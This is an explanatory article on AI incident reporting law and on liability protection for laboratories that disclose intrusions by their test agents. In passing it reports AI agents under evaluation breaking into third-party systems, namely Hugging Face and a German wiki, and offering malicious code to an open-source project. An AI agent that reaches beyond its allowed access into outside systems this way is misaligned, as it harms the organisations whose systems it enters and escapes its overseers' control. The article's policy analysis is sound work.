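The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories, including updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

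The Code also requires signatories to give third parties clear channels for reporting incidents and to monitor sources such as news reports. A laboratory that applied these requirements to its own evaluations would check other organisations' incident reports for signs of its agents, as a control cell should.

Test incidents may still fall outside the European rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the reporting duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never released. The duty could apply to that attack anyway, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the deadline.

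#### Why faster reports would not have been enough

None of these deadlines would have helped anyone recognise the test sooner in July. They run only from when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected the two investigations, by which time the seven days had already passed. For Anthropic's intrusions, too, the deadlines would have run only from when staff read the transcripts.

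A reporting law could help indirectly if the authority compared reports from victims and developers, as a CERT does. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list affected organisations.

Both parties to the July incident called for changes to the law. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for a duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked on 21 August for SB 53 to be extended to models in training and evaluation. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the malicious code that AISI's agent offered to an open-source project.

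In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. A short addition to any new rule would close the gap for affected organisations by requiring anyone who must report an intrusion to the state to first tell the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

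### Whether admitting it pays

An early admission shows the affected organisation who was responsible, which is the fact it would find hardest to prove in court. It can also attract regulators. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face after OpenAI identified itself, and members of Congress demanded its records.

A laboratory could have a strong financial incentive to stay silent about an intrusion. For example, if admitting an intrusion costs $10 million and a concealed one comes to light one time in five, concealment is cheaper on average unless exposure costs more than $50 million. The chance of discovery may be lower than one in five for quiet intrusions like Anthropic's.

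Existing fines would change this calculation only in some places. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million if that turnover is $20 billion. But these penalties concern reports to the authorities, so a laboratory could file on time and still not tell the affected organisation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless disclosed incidents. They may have judged that the incidents would become public anyway, as happened when outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. We cannot know how many incidents other laboratories have kept quiet about.

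Supporters of legal protection argue that a laboratory will call sooner if the call cannot be used against it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits. Some rules already offer limited reassurance. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither prevents an affected organisation from suing.

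The argument against protection from liability is that it may excuse carelessness. Containment costs money and slows down tests. If a laboratory could escape liability by telephoning within an hour, it might spend less on containment and leave strangers to pay for the damage. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in the Mondaq commentary, calls such costs "a classic externality", meaning a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

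The law could stop courts from treating a laboratory's call to say "that agent was ours" as an admission of fault, while still letting the affected organisation use the logs and claim the cost of repairs. This would give laboratories one less reason to delay the call without reducing what they might owe for a badly contained test.

Protection should also depend on what the laboratory does before and after the call. The laboratory could lose protection if it failed to stop its runs, withheld evidence the organisation needed to check the claim, or called only after learning that somebody else was about to reveal the incident. A laboratory that had ignored earlier warnings would remain liable for the intrusion, even if it called promptly.
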